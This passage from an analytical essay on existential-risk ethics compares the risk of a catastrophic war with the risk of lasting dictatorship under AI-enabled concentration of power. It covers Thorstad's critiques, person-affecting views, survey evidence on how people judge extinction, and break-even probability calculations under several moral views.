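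People can believe both that risk is high and that the future is enormously valuable if they expect the danger to end soon. If risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has good reason to do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

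He is unconvinced by three common reasons for expecting safety. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how it would become wise enough to reduce the risk so much. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but an economic model that predicts this assumes that societies spend their money optimally and that consumption causes the danger, when most of it comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a hostile AI or a deliberately spread plague could follow them.

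Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single power able to manage every risk. If that is the most likely way to make the future long, people who value the far future most have a reason to favour concentrating power. A world of many powers might instead face the same risk of war every century. With w at 20% and O at 56%, each century would have about a 9% chance of closing the future permanently, and Thorstad's formula implies that it would stay open for only about ten more centuries on average.

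Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes further objections to calculations like Bostrom's. Reducing the total risk over a billion years by a millionth of a percentage point is harder than it sounds, because humanity would then need at least that chance of lasting a billion years, which requires a risk below about two in a million per century. People today can reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now. If the risk is 20% per century, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives fall to about four billion.

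The future population may also be much smaller than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad cites the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, wars and famines that permanently reduce the population could prevent roughly a tenth to a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would. Thorstad admits that birth rates are uncertain, but he doubts that technology or religious groups with large families will reverse the decline.

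These arguments greatly reduce V but change the comparison surprisingly little. If a century of human life is worth about as much as the lives of everyone alive today, then V is 4 for a future worth four centuries, and the break-even L rises from 9% to about 12%. With 25 billion future lives, V is about 3 and L is 13 to 14%. Thorstad's challenges are therefore much stronger objections to spending everything on tiny reductions in risk than to preferring a diffuse world.

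His conclusion also depends on confidence that the risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it falls immediately to 0.001%. The average value of the future is then about 10,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the safe possibility. Critics object that such averages let enormously valuable but unlikely outcomes outweigh everything else.

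One alternative is that value has an upper limit. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with no war and little suffering. Most people would refuse to trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of an even better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value is limited in this way, the future can still matter more than the people alive today, but not a million times more.

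### If only people who exist count

Other philosophers think that morality is mainly about the people who exist, and that creating happy people has little or no value in itself. On this view, extinction would still be a disaster. The forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that everyone alive would die prematurely, 7.6 billion people when the post appeared. But Parfit's ranking would reverse, because a war that killed 99% of humanity would already have done almost all the harm.

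Permanence also matters much less on this view. If a dictatorship lasted a million years, nearly all of its subjects would be people who don't yet exist. Most people who see no value in creating happy lives still think it bad to create miserable ones, so they would object to a permanent dictatorship that terrorized its subjects, but would have much less reason to object to one whose subjects were contented.

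For people alive today, the main costs are being killed in the war or spending the rest of their lives under a dictator. Let q be the harm of living under the dictator as a fraction of the harm of being killed. If we ignore the suffering of the war's survivors, the two worlds are equally bad when

L × q = w × D

With w at 20% and D at 60%, L is 12% if life under the dictator is as bad as death, 24% if it is half as bad, and 48% if it is a quarter as bad. The chance of recovery drops out of the equation because few people alive today would live to see civilization recover. Option value, the main reason for preferring chaos, is then very small.

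### How ordinary people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested whether most people disagree with Parfit in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, which also makes the experiment closer to Case B than to Case C. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations. They didn't say what caused the deaths.

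Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no deaths and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers also tried four other versions. In one, they replaced the people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, they asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and reminded them that humanity could recover if some people survived. In the last, they described a utopia without war, crime or depression that would follow unless everyone died. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

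| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working on or committed to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Among the public, every difference from the basic question was statistically significant except the American result for sterilization, which fell just short of significance. The percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in another order, including a third of the students who answered the basic question.

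Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend not to think about the distant future. The results for zebras and sterilization support this, because more people found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe caused less immediate human suffering. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning were also more likely to agree with Parfit, which could mean that more reflection would lead people to his view. But even after a reminder to think about long-term consequences, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, only about half of the British public and 39% of the American public agreed with him. Clear majorities of the public agreed only after hearing that the future would be wonderful.

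None of the versions had participants compare a catastrophe with a dictatorship, which is the choice considered here. The utopia version also guaranteed recovery and a good future after the catastrophe, while survivors in the Case B example have a 56% chance of an open future that they might then use badly.

Newer surveys suggest that people care about preventing extinction but rank other goals above it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 to 70% of American and Chinese participants said extinction within about a century would be bad. In one American survey, 63% agreed that preventing it should be society's highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.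 A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change people's priorities.

Surveys show that a government that risked a war for the sake of future generations would be relying on a moral view most of its citizens probably don't share, though surveys can't settle whether Parfit was right.

### Gambling with other people's lives

Many people would reject the whole calculation because they believe no one may gamble billions of lives to keep options open, however large the expected benefit. The people who died in the war wouldn't have agreed to the gamble, and most of those who benefited would not be born for centuries. Thorstad lists several ideas that could support this objection, including rights, risk aversion, and limits on adding up many people's benefits to outweigh harm to others.

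The objection is strongest against someone who would start a war to prevent a dictatorship, because that person would be killing people as a means of keeping the future open. It is weaker against a government that declines to hand its AI to a single world authority, because that government isn't attacking anyone and may be trying to prevent war.

Supporters of a diffuse world can also reply that concentrating power gambles with everyone's freedom, possibly forever, and that nobody can ask future generations to consent to that either. If people have a right not to have their lives gambled away, that right may also cover their freedom. We therefore can't use a ban on such gambles to decide which world to prefer when both are risky, although it can rule out particular ways of bringing one about.

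Risk aversion doesn't clearly favour either world, because a cautious person will fear war more if they think extinction is the worst outcome, and dictatorship more if they think eternal terror is worse. But caution about weak evidence favours avoiding war, because we can be much more confident that the war would kill billions of people than that it would leave the survivors a free choice. The death toll in Case B might be 35 to 80% of humanity, while the estimates of O range from 8 to 83%.

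### Which conclusions change

The table compares these views, using the Case B example with w at 20%. A diffuse world is preferable only if the chance of a lasting dictatorship in a concentrated world is higher than the figure shown.

| Moral view | Break-even L |
|---|---|
| Only an open future matters | 9% |
| Future lives dominate, and unfree futures are worthless | 9% |
| The future is worth about four centuries | 12% |
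| Everyone alive today matters as much as the whole open future (V = 1) | 22% |
| Only people alive today count, and dictatorship is half as bad as death | 24% |
| Future lives dominate, and unfree futures are 90% as good as free ones | 47% |
| Only people alive today count, and dictatorship is a quarter as bad as death | 48% |

On all of these views, someone should prefer concentration if they put the chance of lasting dictatorship in a concentrated world, L, below about 9%, and diffusion if they put it above about 48%. Between those values, the answer depends on the moral view, and many plausible estimates of L lie in that range. Someone who rejects gambling with lives would not accept that starting the war was permissible, whatever the value of L.

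The choice of moral view matters much less in Case A. A 20% chance of losing 1% of humanity is an expected loss of 0.2% of humanity, which raises the break-even L by less than a tenth of a percentage point if the future is worth four centuries. The answer in Case A depends mainly on whether the war would lead to tyranny.

In Case C, the break-even L varies more between moral views. With the same 20% chance of war and the middle estimate of O, it is 13% if only an open future matters, 18% if the future is worth four centuries, and 40% if only people alive today count and dictatorship is half as bad as death. A 20% chance is probably far too high for a war that kills 99% of humanity. The three figures fall in proportion to the chance of war, so at 1% they would be about 0.7%, 0.9% and 2%.
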